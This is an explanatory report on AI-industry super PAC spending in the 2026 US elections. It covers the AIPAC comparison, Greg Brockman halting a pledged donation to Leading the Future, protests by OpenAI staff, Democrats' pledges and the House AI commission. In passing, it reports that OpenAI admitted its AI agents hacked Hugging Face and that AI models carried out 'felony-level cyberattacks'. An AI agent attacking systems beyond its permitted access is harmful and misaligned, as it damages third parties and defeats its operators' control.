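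Publicising a donor works as an attack only when voters already dislike what the donor stands for. While most Americans sympathised with Israel, few voters objected to AIPAC, so publicity about its money did little harm.

The tactic fails completely when the donor is hidden. Even if the donor is deeply unpopular, the candidate keeps all 2,000 votes because nobody finds out in time to object. AIPAC hid its role this way in Illinois. A late burst of spending can have a similar effect even when the donor is on record, because opponents have only a few days to tell voters who is paying.

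However, a group that hides its role in a race loses some influence, since politicians cannot fear a donor they do not know about. AIPAC faced this tradeoff in Michigan after El-Sayed won his primary. Allies of Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee, wanted AIPAC's help without its name attached, and suggested that its donors give to a super PAC supporting him. AIPAC officials refused because they wanted a visible role in defeating El-Sayed, Axios reported. But a group that reveals itself just after the vote, as UDP did in Illinois, may get most of the benefits of both secrecy and publicity. Voters find out too late to react, while the winner and other politicians still learn whose money it was.

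The example covers only advertisements that support a candidate. Attack advertisements are harder to turn against the candidates who benefit, because several rivals may gain and none has to defend the donor. But they can backfire by helping the target raise money and attract attention, as LTF's attacks may have done for Alex Bores.

### Where the comparison is strong

AI money most resembles AIPAC money in its advertising. In a special House primary in New Jersey in early 2026, UDP ran nearly $2 million of ads attacking Tom Malinowski, a former congressman, partly over his votes on ICE. The ads did not mention Israel, according to Axios' *AIPAC's plan to sink progressives* (2026). LTF likewise attacked Bores over his former employer's work for immigration authorities, although its real objection was to his AI law.

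Both attacks also achieved little for their funders. Malinowski was a pro-Israel Democrat who was open to some limits on military aid. He lost to Analilia Mejia, who is much more critical of Israel. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same AI law.

AIPAC and the AI networks also both spent heavily on Democratic primaries in safe seats. Kohr's wish to "send a message to detractors" closely matches what White and others think LTF was doing to Bores. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, said AI groups had spent more than $50 million by August and pro-Israel groups had spent a roughly similar amount.

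The public may dislike AI as much as it dislikes AIPAC's cause. An NBC News poll that Common Dreams cited in June found that 56% of respondents viewed AI negatively. A Heatmap News poll found that Americans opposed data centres by 71% to 21%, a swing of 49 points in a year. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported an October poll in which voters in key states considered AI campaign money more toxic than AIPAC's. But this opinion can affect votes only if voters recognise the donor. LTF was barely a year old, while AIPAC had spent heavily in three election cycles and an activist coalition was devoted to publicising its name.

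### Where it is weaker

The comparison is weakest on what the donors want. AIPAC and its allies all spend to elect supporters of Israel, so voters can infer something about a candidate's views from AIPAC's support. They cannot tell from the term "AI money" alone whether a candidate's donors want strict or weak AI rules. AI and tech groups spent a combined total of more than $29 million for and against Bores, according to WYSU (2026).

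AIPAC money was also easier to refuse than LTF's. AIPAC's PAC and its members gave directly to campaigns, so a Democrat could return the money, an option that Democrats supported by LTF do not have. Rep. Pat Ryan of New York returned his in July 2026 after he and 102 other House Democrats voted to block $3.3 billion in aid to Israel.

Lara Friedman, president of the Foundation for Middle East Peace, told The Intercept (2025) that refusing AIPAC's money "doesn't mean anything" on its own, because AIPAC would find other ways to help. She said candidates' positions on the issues would matter more. Her point applies even more strongly to AI, where a candidate could keep a pledge to refuse the money and still vote to override every state AI law.

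LTF is more vulnerable than AIPAC to losing a single donor. AIPAC can ask a large membership to give, but LTF got almost all its known money from three households. If one of them is embarrassed and stops giving, LTF could lose a third of its income.

The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) compares how the two lobbies reacted to unpopularity. By late October, the AI networks had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, far less than on the primaries. The Intercept thinks they were probably responding to a public backlash "in the same way that AIPAC has". The comparison is not quite right, because AIPAC's super PAC, UDP, increased its spending and hid more of it. The AI networks may also have pulled back because candidates in safe seats need little help after winning their primaries.

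Some criticism of AIPAC draws on prejudice against Jews, a problem with no parallel in the AI debate. Van Jones, a Democratic commentator, told Michigan Public that people may criticise AIPAC or Israel but should not portray an American organisation as a front for a foreign government, because this revives an old stereotype that Jews are disloyal to the United States. UDP's spokesman, Patrick Dorton, complained that candidates on the left attacked AIPAC and no other group. The campaign against AI money partly answers that complaint by applying the same objection to donors with no connection to Israel. But politicians who use "AIPAC" as shorthand for everything wrong with political money still risk encouraging the prejudice Jones describes.

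### Is all AI money equally bad?

Andrabi thinks the comparison holds. He includes Anthropic alongside OpenAI and Meta, and argues that any candidate backed by AI super PACs is complicit in Trump's wars "no matter what votes they take". He wants a national halt to new data centres and eventually public ownership of the AI industry. Someone with those aims has little reason to prefer Public First to LTF, because both want a private AI industry to continue.

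Colin McGlynn, Demand Progress's AI policy adviser, makes a narrower argument. He told The American Prospect that politicians lose credibility on regulation if they take money from people who say "don't regulate anything". He objects to the donor's aims, so his argument would not obviously apply to a donor who wants stricter rules. Casar's August statement was close to this view.

Andrabi has a good argument about methods. Public First's network helped Foushee with a late rush of ads that did not mention AI, and voters had as little chance to understand that spending as if LTF had paid for it. However, a super PAC also spent heavily for Nida Allam, whom Andrabi's group supported in that race. If unlimited outside money is wrong whatever its purpose, that spending was wrong too, but if its purpose can excuse it, Public First's purpose should also be considered.

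McGlynn's distinction is more accurate but harder to turn into a slogan. Voters can easily understand a promise to "reject AI money", but most wouldn't follow a promise to "reject money from AI donors who want federal law to override state law". Rivals can also use the simpler slogan against candidates who want strict rules, as Lasher did when he attacked Bores over his AI backers. That attack was fair by Andrabi's standard but misdirected by McGlynn's.

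## Did outside pressure make OpenAI's president stop giving?

Casar cited one donor's decision as evidence that the pressure was working. Greg Brockman had written to OpenAI staff in June that he and his wife Anna had no plans to give LTF more money. That was eight weeks before Casar's August interview, but the public did not learn of the message until The New York Times reported it on 30 September.

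Casar's August remarks therefore cannot have caused the decision. He had complained about AI companies' election spending in May, when he first called for an AI tax, but nothing links that complaint to Brockman. However, Casar credited progressives in general, some of whom had been attacking AI money since March. Whether they deserve the credit depends on how much they influenced Brockman compared with OpenAI's employees, a boycott of ChatGPT and his own doubts about LTF.

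### The $25 million that never came

Brockman supported LTF from its launch, when Fortune named him as one of its main backers. LTF said that he and his wife would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which summarises reports by the Times and The Wall Street Journal. In February 2026, LTF told the Times that the second half would come by the end of March, but it had not come by the end of June.

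This pledge is easy to confuse with another $50 million figure. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) reported for the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the Brockmans had given a combined $50 million to two super PAC networks. Half went to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump, and LTF received the other $25 million.

| Date | Event |
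|---|---|
| August 2025 | LTF launches with Brockman's support |
| 12 September 2025 | The Brockmans give LTF $25 million |
| February 2026 | LTF says their second $25 million will come by the end of March |
| 31 March 2026 | The deadline passes without a payment |
| May 2026 | OpenAI staff question a senior executive about LTF, and Brockman says he disagrees with some of its spending |
| 1 June 2026 | OpenAI states that no outside political group speaks for it |
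| 11 June 2026 | Brockman tells staff he has no plans to give more |
| 15 July 2026 | Wired reports that OpenAI employees have given to a rival super PAC |
| 6 August 2026 | Casar predicts that LTF will become toxic |
| 30 September 2026 | The Times reports Brockman's message, and Casar says the pressure is working |

The missed deadline casts some doubt on the claim that staff forced Brockman to stop giving. Their best-documented protests began in May, when the money was already at least a month late. In February he was still defending his political donations. Gizmodo reported that he presented himself to Wired as an apolitical founder who wanted AI to benefit everyone.

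The reason for the delay is unknown, because the Brockmans' representative and LTF both declined to comment to the Times. The Brockmans may have been waiting to see how LTF spent the first half. LTF may also not have needed the second half yet, because Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given it another $25 million in February.

### The complaints inside OpenAI

At a meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with LTF. One employee told the AI news site Transformer that the meeting was tense, according to its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Employees were also disappointed that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. OpenAI later dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill.

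OpenAI responded to the questions about LTF on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company wrote that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It said the Brockmans supported LTF in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI did not direct LTF's activities or have visibility into its operations.

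Some employees welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, who works on making AI systems behave as people intend, said he was happy with it and disliked a lot of what he had heard about LTF. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, said staff could now show the post to people who work in Congress. His remark suggests that LTF had become a practical problem for employees who wanted lawmakers to take OpenAI's support for regulation seriously.

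But the post left out that Lehane had advised on setting up LTF. Transformer reported that people in AI policy believed he had also picked Josh Vlasto to help lead it, and neither OpenAI nor LTF denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs LTF's nonprofit arm, had texted Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say".

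LTF replied that OpenAI had never funded any part of the network, and that Vlasto and Zac Moffatt made all its decisions. OpenAI said Lehane had given advice at the start but was no longer involved. Leamer may have been imprecise, since LTF pays for his group and Brockman had paid for much of LTF. But if someone that senior in the network thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's, employees had good reason to worry that others would too.

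The post also criticised political groups that fake grassroots support. Days later, Leamer's group, part of the LTF network, admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous X accounts that posed as ordinary users. The admission embarrassed OpenAI again, just after it had distanced itself from LTF.

### Did employees force Brockman to back down?

Ten days after the post, Brockman told staff on OpenAI's internal Slack that he felt "terrible" that LTF kept reflecting on the company. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) also quotes him as saying, "I’ve been thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it."

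He could have meant that he wanted to change LTF or to repair the damage to OpenAI. If he wanted to change LTF, he had not given up on it altogether. LTF was already changing some of its positions. By June it had endorsed New York's RAISE Act, although it was spending millions of dollars to defeat the act's sponsor, Alex Bores. Leamer's group had also endorsed the stronger Illinois bill shortly after OpenAI did. Transformer noted that these shifts matched OpenAI's but did not show that Brockman had asked for them.

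The fullest account of the dispute is Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, which Semafor published two days after the Times broke the story. The Times obtained Brockman's message, while Lovely drew on internal Slack messages. His account begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the post for employees.

The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm summarised Lovely's findings in *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026). Engineers and researchers were furious about Brockman's support for LTF. They warned managers that it was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, which takes a stricter line on safety. Managers acknowledged the damage to the company's reputation.

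Employee pressure is the explanation with the best evidence. Employees complained shortly before Brockman's message, and he gave the same reason they had. They also had leverage, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic for a small number of researchers and could not easily replace those who left.

Still, "forced" is probably too strong. Employees could not stop Brockman from spending his own money, and the second payment was already overdue before the May meeting. He was also writing to the people who had complained, so he had reason to stress their concerns. If he had already decided not to pay for another reason, he could have presented the decision as a concession to them.

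### What the employees' donations show

OpenAI employees had been giving to candidates on the other side before Brockman wrote his message. By early June they had given $50,000 to Bores and about $53,000 to Scott Wiener, a longtime supporter of AI safety rules who was running for Congress in San Francisco, according to donation records compiled by Transformer. Federal donations by OpenAI employees totaled $12.6 million in the same records, but $12.5 million of that was Brockman's half of the couple's gift.

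The gifts that attracted the most attention went to the Guardrails Alliance, the small super PAC opposed to LTF. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that seven current employees had given it more than $215,000. The research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe gave $200,000 of this, so the total reflects how strongly he felt more than how many of his colleagues agreed.

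Cerón Uribe gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, one of the super PACs that supported Bores. Including his gifts to individual candidates, he spent at least $428,000 on the campaign. He told Wired that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. He called the donation to Guardrails an "easy" decision because the group was pushing back against Brockman and other technology billionaires.

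News of these gifts cannot explain Brockman's message either. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, reported the super PAC's launch eight days after Brockman wrote the message, and Wired did not report the employees' donations until mid-July. Some employees may have given before he wrote it, because the group's filing for the period to 30 June lists Cerón Uribe's gift. But gifts from at least three others were due to appear only in later filings, so the message did not end the dissent.

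Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the donations suggested OpenAI's employees felt able to oppose their leaders openly. Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that wants companies to disclose more of their political spending, warned that executives' contributions can be a serious risk to a company. He thought boards should consider the effect on the company's reputation when executives' politics overlap with its business. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not publicly responded to the donations by then.

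### Did Brockman have his own doubts?

In his May interview, Brockman said he did not agree with all of LTF's spending decisions, according to Stan's account of the Journal's report. Lehane was also telling reporters that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics". If Brockman already had doubts about the spending by March, they could explain the missed deadline better than the staff protests do.

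But he expressed these doubts in the same month that employees confronted Lehane. He may have come to his doubts on his own, or he may have wanted a polite way to distance himself from an unpopular group.

By May, LTF had spent heavily against Bores, and that may well be what troubled him. Pho and Waldron wrote that Brockman "really didn't want" Bores to win. Brockman's donation is weak evidence of that, because he gave it more than a month before Bores entered the race, and LTF says its two leaders choose whom to support or oppose.

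### The ChatGPT boycott

QuitGPT, a campaign that asks people to cancel ChatGPT, probably mattered less. Its organisers claimed 700,000 pledges by mid-June, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). People who pledged may not have cancelled, and even 700,000 cancellations would be a small share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

The boycott was also a response to Brockman's $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. People who wanted to punish OpenAI for his support of Trump would have had little reason to return just because he stopped giving to LTF. In his message, he wrote about a distraction for "people here", meaning OpenAI's staff, and did not mention customers. The boycott may still have contributed indirectly to his decision by making employees more worried about the company's reputation.

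### How much credit do progressives deserve?

Progressives had begun attacking AI money well before Brockman wrote his message. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Usamah Andrabi of Justice Democrats did so in March, and advocacy organisations asked Democrats to reject LTF's support in April. In early June, The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies, accused OpenAI of lying about its role in creating LTF.

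This campaigning could have worked through the staff. If critics made LTF notorious and tied it to OpenAI, employees would have heard about it from friends, reporters and people in Congress, and then complained to their managers. Brockman's phrase about LTF "reflecting on the company" fits that account well. The Guardrails Alliance also said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI led to the reversal, though it had an interest in saying so.

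In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) attributed the decision to a staff backlash that Transformer's reporting had helped to fuel. They write for Transformer, so they are not neutral either, but its articles did give employees specific reasons to doubt what OpenAI was telling them.

The employees who spoke publicly were mostly researchers who wanted rules for advanced AI. Their movement is different from the progressive one Casar leads, though both dislike LTF. Some of the researchers may also be progressives, but their public complaints were about AI regulation and LTF's tactics. Casar's claim is therefore partly right at best. Progressives probably helped make LTF embarrassing, while employees made that embarrassment a problem Brockman had to deal with.

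News coverage in October made the outside pressure look more decisive than it was by mixing events from before and after the message. Yildirim wrote that the decision followed an "intense backlash", but several of her examples came later. Politico's story comparing LTF to the Death Star appeared in July, the same month OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 100 Democratic campaign staffers wrote their open letter against LTF in September.

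These later events could have discouraged Brockman from changing his mind. He had told staff only that he had no plans to give more "at this time", and LTF had still not received his second payment when the Times reported the message. Any influence from Casar's August interview would have come at this stage, but there is no evidence of it, and Johnson's report of Casar's reaction contains no sign of inside knowledge of the decision.

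### What LTF lost

The $25 million that Brockman decided not to give was a large sum even for LTF. Its lead super PAC had received $75.8 million by the end of June, and the second payment would have brought that to just over $100 million.

Even so, LTF was not short of money in the last weeks of the campaign. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in cash across its network, according to Bot Mutiny. Hashim and Irwin put its cash at more than $20 million in mid-October. Either amount was more than twice its general election spending, so LTF probably did not need Brockman's second payment for this campaign.

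LTF may find it harder to raise money for the next election. It reported no new donations between July and September, which Hashim and Irwin took as a sign that it was "in dire straits". That is a strange description of a group that still has plenty to spend, and LTF may not be asking for more money. Hashim and Irwin expected it to regroup for 2028 with a more partisan plan.

Ron Conway's regret may be a more worrying sign for LTF. In October, Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said the Democratic donor regretted giving to the network. LTF could easily replace the $500,000 he gave, but it wanted support from donors in both parties, and he was one of its few prominent Democrats. Hashim and Irwin thought LTF had alienated such donors with partisan moves, a problem that Casar's campaign could make worse.

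## How did Democrats respond?

No prominent Democrat appears to have directly answered Casar's September appeal, and most did very little about AI money. A handful signed a pledge to reject LTF, while nearly all the Democrats LTF endorsed kept quiet about the endorsement.

The DNC's rule on disavowing super PACs came after the election and covers only the 2028 presidential primaries. The party's House and Senate campaign committees do not seem to have announced any policy on AI money.

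### Who promised to reject Leading the Future?

QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a pledge to reject LTF, is the closest thing to the promise Casar wanted. QuitGPT, which organises the ChatGPT boycott, drew it up with more than 50 grassroots groups, including Indivisible, the Sunrise Movement and End Citizens United. Casar signed it, as did Sen. Ed Markey of Massachusetts, Rep. Pat Ryan of New York and two House candidates, Angela Gonzales-Torres in California and Tom Perriello in Virginia. Ryan, who said he was one of the first to sign, also mentioned "felony-level cyberattacks" by AI models, attacks that companies disclosed in the summer, so the pledge probably dates from late summer or autumn.

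In his statement for the pledge, Casar wrote, "We must reject support from the billionaires trying to stop all AI regulation." This matches his August wording and helps clarify that he did not mean donors who want stricter rules. "Support", unlike "money", would also cover a super PAC's advertisements.

Perriello distinguished between donors even more clearly. He praised the "true architects of AI" for begging policymakers to take the risks seriously, and attacked executives who spend dark money to drown out those warnings. He could presumably accept Public First's help without breaking his word.

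Naming a single group makes the pledge easy to understand, and QuitGPT runs a tracker where voters can look up their representative. But LTF could get around the pledge by spending through a committee with a new name, as AIPAC did in Illinois.

Most of the known signers also gave up little. LTF was never likely to support Casar or Markey, who want much stricter rules than it does. The pledge was useful to Gonzales-Torres's campaign because she was running in the district of Rep. Jimmy Gomez, whom LTF had endorsed. She said that any elected official who accepted its money had sided with people "profiting off our pain and problems".

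Some politicians went further than the pledge. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already asked Democrats to refuse all AI money, and Bernie Sanders called on them to turn down super PAC money, especially from groups linked to AI, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*. Sanders also introduced the Abolish Super PACs Act, with Rep. Ro Khanna as a sponsor in the House.

Jack Schlossberg told voters in Manhattan that he had not accepted AI PAC money, although Ron Conway, who helped fund Leading the Future's Democratic arm, had given to his campaign. In Illinois, state House candidate Paul Kendrick said he did not want help from a PAC funded by Meta. Transformer reported both cases in *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*.

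### The Democrats whom LTF endorsed

On 15 April 2026, The Tech Oversight Project published *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), an appeal to Democrats whom LTF had endorsed. It named Gomez, Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. Thirteen other organisations joined the appeal, including groups that work on children's online safety.

The letter argued that LTF's donors were Trump's allies and that pre-emption would wipe out state laws protecting children and workers. The claim about the donors had some basis, since the Brockmans had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., but it did not fit Conway, a prominent Democratic donor.

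LTF then endorsed three more House Democrats, Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. All three had called for AI regulation for reasons including privacy, security, jobs and the environment, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*.

Hoyle gave the fullest answer, and she changed it several times. She is a progressive in a safe seat and had called the White House's attempt to override state AI laws a "Big Tech backroom deal", so she was an odd choice for LTF, which had supported the attempt. She first told Transformer that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people". Her spokesman, Edward Walrod, added that she had not sought the endorsement and had learned of it only when LTF announced it.

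Transformer then asked LTF for comment. Shortly afterwards, Hoyle's office sent a different statement, then revised it several times. In the final version, Hoyle said LTF had endorsed her because it was trying to build "a broader coalition around AI regulation", and that she did not believe in ignoring the industry. There is no evidence that LTF complained to her, though the timing raises the possibility.

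Walrod's explanations were also hard to reconcile. He said the endorsement followed a questionnaire that Hoyle had filled in for Build American AI, LTF's nonprofit arm, so she had given the network a reason to consider her. He also said that, as far as the campaign knew, LTF had not given her money or spent any on her, and that there were "no finances to necessarily reject here". Yet Think Big had disclosed spending $292,419 on advertisements for her. Transformer acknowledged that her team may not have realised that Think Big belongs to LTF's network. If so, few Oregon voters would have known either.

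Menendez's office did not reply to Transformer, and a spokesman for Torres did not answer its specific questions. Transformer wrote that Hoyle would have been the first politician to publicly distance herself from an LTF endorsement, which suggests none of the five members named in the April letter had done so.

Silence was probably the safest choice for all of them. An incumbent in a safe seat does not need the advertisements, but disowning them would draw voters' attention to a connection most had not noticed. It could also annoy a group that had millions of dollars left and was already spending heavily against Alex Bores. Casar's campaign was meant to make silence riskier, but it does not seem to have done so for these members before the election.

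### The House Democrats' commission on AI

House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy on 9 December 2025. Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee co-chair it. Zoe Lofgren of California and Frank Pallone of New Jersey joined them because they are the senior Democrats on House committees that deal with technology. Lieu promised innovation and "sensible guardrails" in *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission*, from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office.

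Critics immediately attacked the choice of members. Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) ranked the panel's leaders among the House Democrats with the deepest ties to large technology companies. It cited their campaign contributions, millions of dollars in technology shares, and support for Republican-backed deregulation bills. The American Prospect (2025) noted that Lofgren was among the top recipients of campaign donations from these companies and had opposed her own party's attempt to restrict them in 2021.

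In January, 11 advocacy groups protested to Jeffries in Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026). They described Gottheimer as a former Microsoft employee with large investments and complained that Lieu had warned against regulating AI quickly. They also accused Gottheimer and Foushee of already giving in to the industry's demands.

Lieu and Foushee responded in Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). Lieu said the commission wanted to get a federal AI standard through Congress, and that he had been asking the White House and technology companies whether they would prefer rules from 17 states or from Congress. Foushee said the commission would make sure that "every American shares in the benefits of AI" and cited her work on civil rights and antitrust. Neither addressed the donations in the remarks Axios printed.

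Money became an issue again in September, after Jeffries told ABC that the commission would present "an aggressive framework" for Congress to act on. Citing a review of campaign finance records by the investigative site The Lever, Goldstein (2026) reported in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* that all five members had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors during the election cycle. Goldstein thought the spending was probably meant to shape the party's AI policy, particularly if Democrats won the House.

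The order of events supports that reading. Jeffries had already appointed Foushee to the commission when Public First's network spent money on her primary, and LTF endorsed Gottheimer after he became a co-chair. Their seats may well have attracted the money, which came too late to have put either of them on the commission.

However, the donors wanted different things from the commission. LTF, which supported Gottheimer, and Public First, which supported Foushee, disagree about pre-emption. A combined total for "AI-linked" money shows how much the industry cares about the commission, but not which policies the donors want it to support.

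The commission's actions are a better guide, though there are few so far. In May the co-chairs spent two days meeting academics, scientists, students and labour experts around San Francisco, according to *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California's Bay Area* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office. In June they refused to support a draft AI bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, they said the draft did not meet "the enormity of the moment".

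Lieu told the Miami Herald that the statement represented only the commission, which would give Jeffries its own framework by the end of the year. The framework's position on pre-emption will be the most revealing part. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Lieu said both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". He added that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill with a minimum federal privacy standard that states could exceed. If the framework also lets states exceed federal standards on AI, LTF's money will have bought little. Goldstein's suspicion will look much stronger if the framework overrides state laws and imposes only light duties in return.

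### Foushee's double position

Foushee is the hardest of these Democrats to judge. An AI-funded network helped her survive her primary, and five months later she introduced the AI tax bill with Casar. In the announcement from Casar's office, she said workers were losing their jobs "while executives and investors line their pockets". The tax would fall on large AI companies, presumably including Anthropic, whose executives and employees have donated to the network that helped her.

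Her support for the bill is evidence against the simplest version of the charge that AI money buys votes, but it is fairly weak evidence because the bill could not pass a Republican House and so did the companies no harm. She also did not obviously defy Public First, whose published priorities are mainly safety rules and state powers, not taxes.

Fear of losing her seat may have influenced her more than gratitude to donors. In January, advocacy groups were accusing her of giving in to the industry. In March, she narrowly beat Nida Allam, who challenged her from the left, and by August she was sponsoring one of the toughest AI bills in Congress. She may have supported such a tax all along, but the close race gave her an obvious reason to move left.

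Whether Foushee met Casar's standard depends on which version applies. She could sign QuitGPT's pledge without disowning anything, because the pledge names only LTF. Under Ocasio-Cortez's broader rule, she would have had to reject Public First's advertisements too. Casar had practical reasons not to press her on this. She belongs to the caucus he chairs, and her seat on Jeffries's commission made her a useful sponsor of his bill.

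Scott Wiener faced the same problem in his race for Congress in San Francisco. Transformer reported that his opponent, Saikat Chakrabarti, criticised him for Public First's support even though Wiener had written California's AI transparency law. A politician's record on AI does not seem to protect them from this criticism.

### Would refusing the money cost Democrats seats?

The most common objection is that Democrats cannot afford to refuse money while Republicans accept it. Ruben Gallego had already made this objection in 2025. Eight of the ten biggest individual donors in 2024 supported Republicans, according to NOTUS. Consultants and advocates also told Axios that some Democrats feared losing even more support in Silicon Valley after the industry moved to the right.

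This objection is weaker when applied to LTF than to donors in general. LTF spent $10.3 million supporting Democrats, and its Democratic arm backed 16 of them, or about $640,000 each. Gallego's Senate race cost $75 million. House races cost much less, so the help could still matter in a close one. But most of the 16 were sitting members, and some of the largest sums went to primaries in safe seats, where a Democrat who refuses help does not hand the seat to a Republican.

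Attack advertisements are a more serious worry. LTF spent many times more opposing Bores than supporting the average Democrat it favored. Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* (2026) reported criticism of candidates who avoided AI for fear of provoking such attacks, even though regulation was popular with voters in both parties. A pledge to refuse AI money does not protect candidates from these attacks. The best reply is Casar's, that a clear position on AI wins more votes than the advertisements take away. The October poll on how toxic AI money had become, reported by Common Dreams, supports him, but voters who tell a pollster they dislike the money may still choose a candidate on other grounds.

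Some Democrats would rather change the law to restrict the money for both parties. Sen. Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin told NOTUS that the country needed campaign finance reform but that *Citizens United* had made it "incredibly challenging". In 2025 Khanna proposed limiting contributions to super PACs to $5,000 a year. That limit closely resembles the cap that the appeals court struck down in 2010, so it would probably need different judges or a constitutional amendment to survive.

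### Do some rich donors deserve an exception?

Jasmine Crockett had objected in 2025 that some billionaires share the party's aims, citing JB Pritzker as an example. Pramila Jayapal had made the same objection more cautiously. Pritzker and George Soros had just spent a combined $3.5 million on a judicial election in Wisconsin, where groups funded by Elon Musk spent more than $18 million on the other side.

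Casar's narrower wording avoids most of this problem. Rejecting only billionaires who are trying to stop AI regulation would not exclude Pritzker or Jayapal's constituents who want to pay higher taxes. But someone would have to decide which donors have good aims, and donors can describe their aims however they like. LTF, for example, says that it wants regulation too.

Another complaint is about progressives' own conduct. Rosen (2026), in *New Progressive Playbook*, pointed out that American Priorities had spent millions on candidates who publicly denounced super PACs and then said they could not control the group's spending. Hoyle's office defended LTF's help in much the same way. Progressives can reasonably argue that the donors' aims differ, but that is an objection to particular donors, not to super PACs as such.

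### Does populism work in every district?

Rep. Vicente Gonzalez, a centrist defending a battleground seat in South Texas, doubted that Casar's politics would work for him. "For sure not in my district," he told NOTUS, adding that Casar "lives in that bubble in Austin." He was responding to Casar's economic agenda, which included a ban on super PACs, not to the later appeal about AI money. A Democrat in a similar seat could easily say the same about attacking AI billionaires.

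Casar answered that populism appeals to swing voters as well as to progressives. He pointed to Josh Riley of New York, who represents one of the country's most competitive districts and wrote a bill with Casar to crack down on utility companies. Pat Ryan, also of New York, signed the pledge against LTF and represents a district that Republicans have targeted. These examples show that the message is not confined to cities like Austin, though they do not prove that it would work in South Texas.

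A candidate can also campaign on AI without adopting the rest of Casar's programme. Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia, a centrist, opened his re-election campaign with an ad about AI and jobs, and told voters that innovation could give everyone "a fair shot at the American dream". An anonymous House Democratic staffer warned Axios that simply condemning data centres could make the party look "myopic and one-sided". Candidates who hold either view can still refuse LTF's help.

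### After the election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and on 18 November House Democrats voted 251 to 11 to nominate Jeffries for speaker. Casar had promised his support months earlier, telling NOTUS that Jeffries had been "very open" to Casar's economic ideas. Casar will now meet weekly with Jeffries, Birenbaum reported. He therefore chose to work with a leader who had technology donors and had built his AI commission around members with ties to the industry.

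Wilkins (2026), in *Hakeem Jeffries Is Bankrolled by the Most Controversial Tech Companies in Existence*, described those donors the day after the election, drawing on research by Sludge. The chief executive and chief operating officer of Anduril, which makes AI-powered weapons, had together given nearly $150,000 to Jeffries's fundraising committees, and Palantir's head of government affairs had given $44,300. These sums are far above the $7,000 that one person can give a candidate, presumably because such committees can divide a cheque between the candidate and other party committees.

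The title exaggerates, because the gifts came from individuals, not LTF, and make up a small part of what a House leader raises. But Jeffries, unlike Hoyle, has donations he could return, and there is no sign that he has returned them.

The Washington Sun reported the day after his nomination that one of Jeffries's staffers had built a program called Caucus Pulse, largely with Anthropic's Claude. According to Mesa's summary of the findings in *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (2026), the program went through 114,647 social media posts, mostly by House members and journalists, over about six weeks. It tracked the party's factions, noted who defended Jeffries against racist attacks and drafted lines for him to use against Republicans.

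In September, after a former Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI, the program produced a memo on how Jeffries should respond. It recommended "hearings/oversight" instead of a bill and, citing Anthropic's donations to Democrats, said he should avoid echoing the researcher's concerns. It is unclear which donations the memo meant, since Anthropic says its gifts to Public First Action may not be used to influence elections.

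Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program and had never used its material. Spokesperson Christie Stephenson called the program a "short-lived experiment" that a staffer had carried out in a personal capacity, without official resources.

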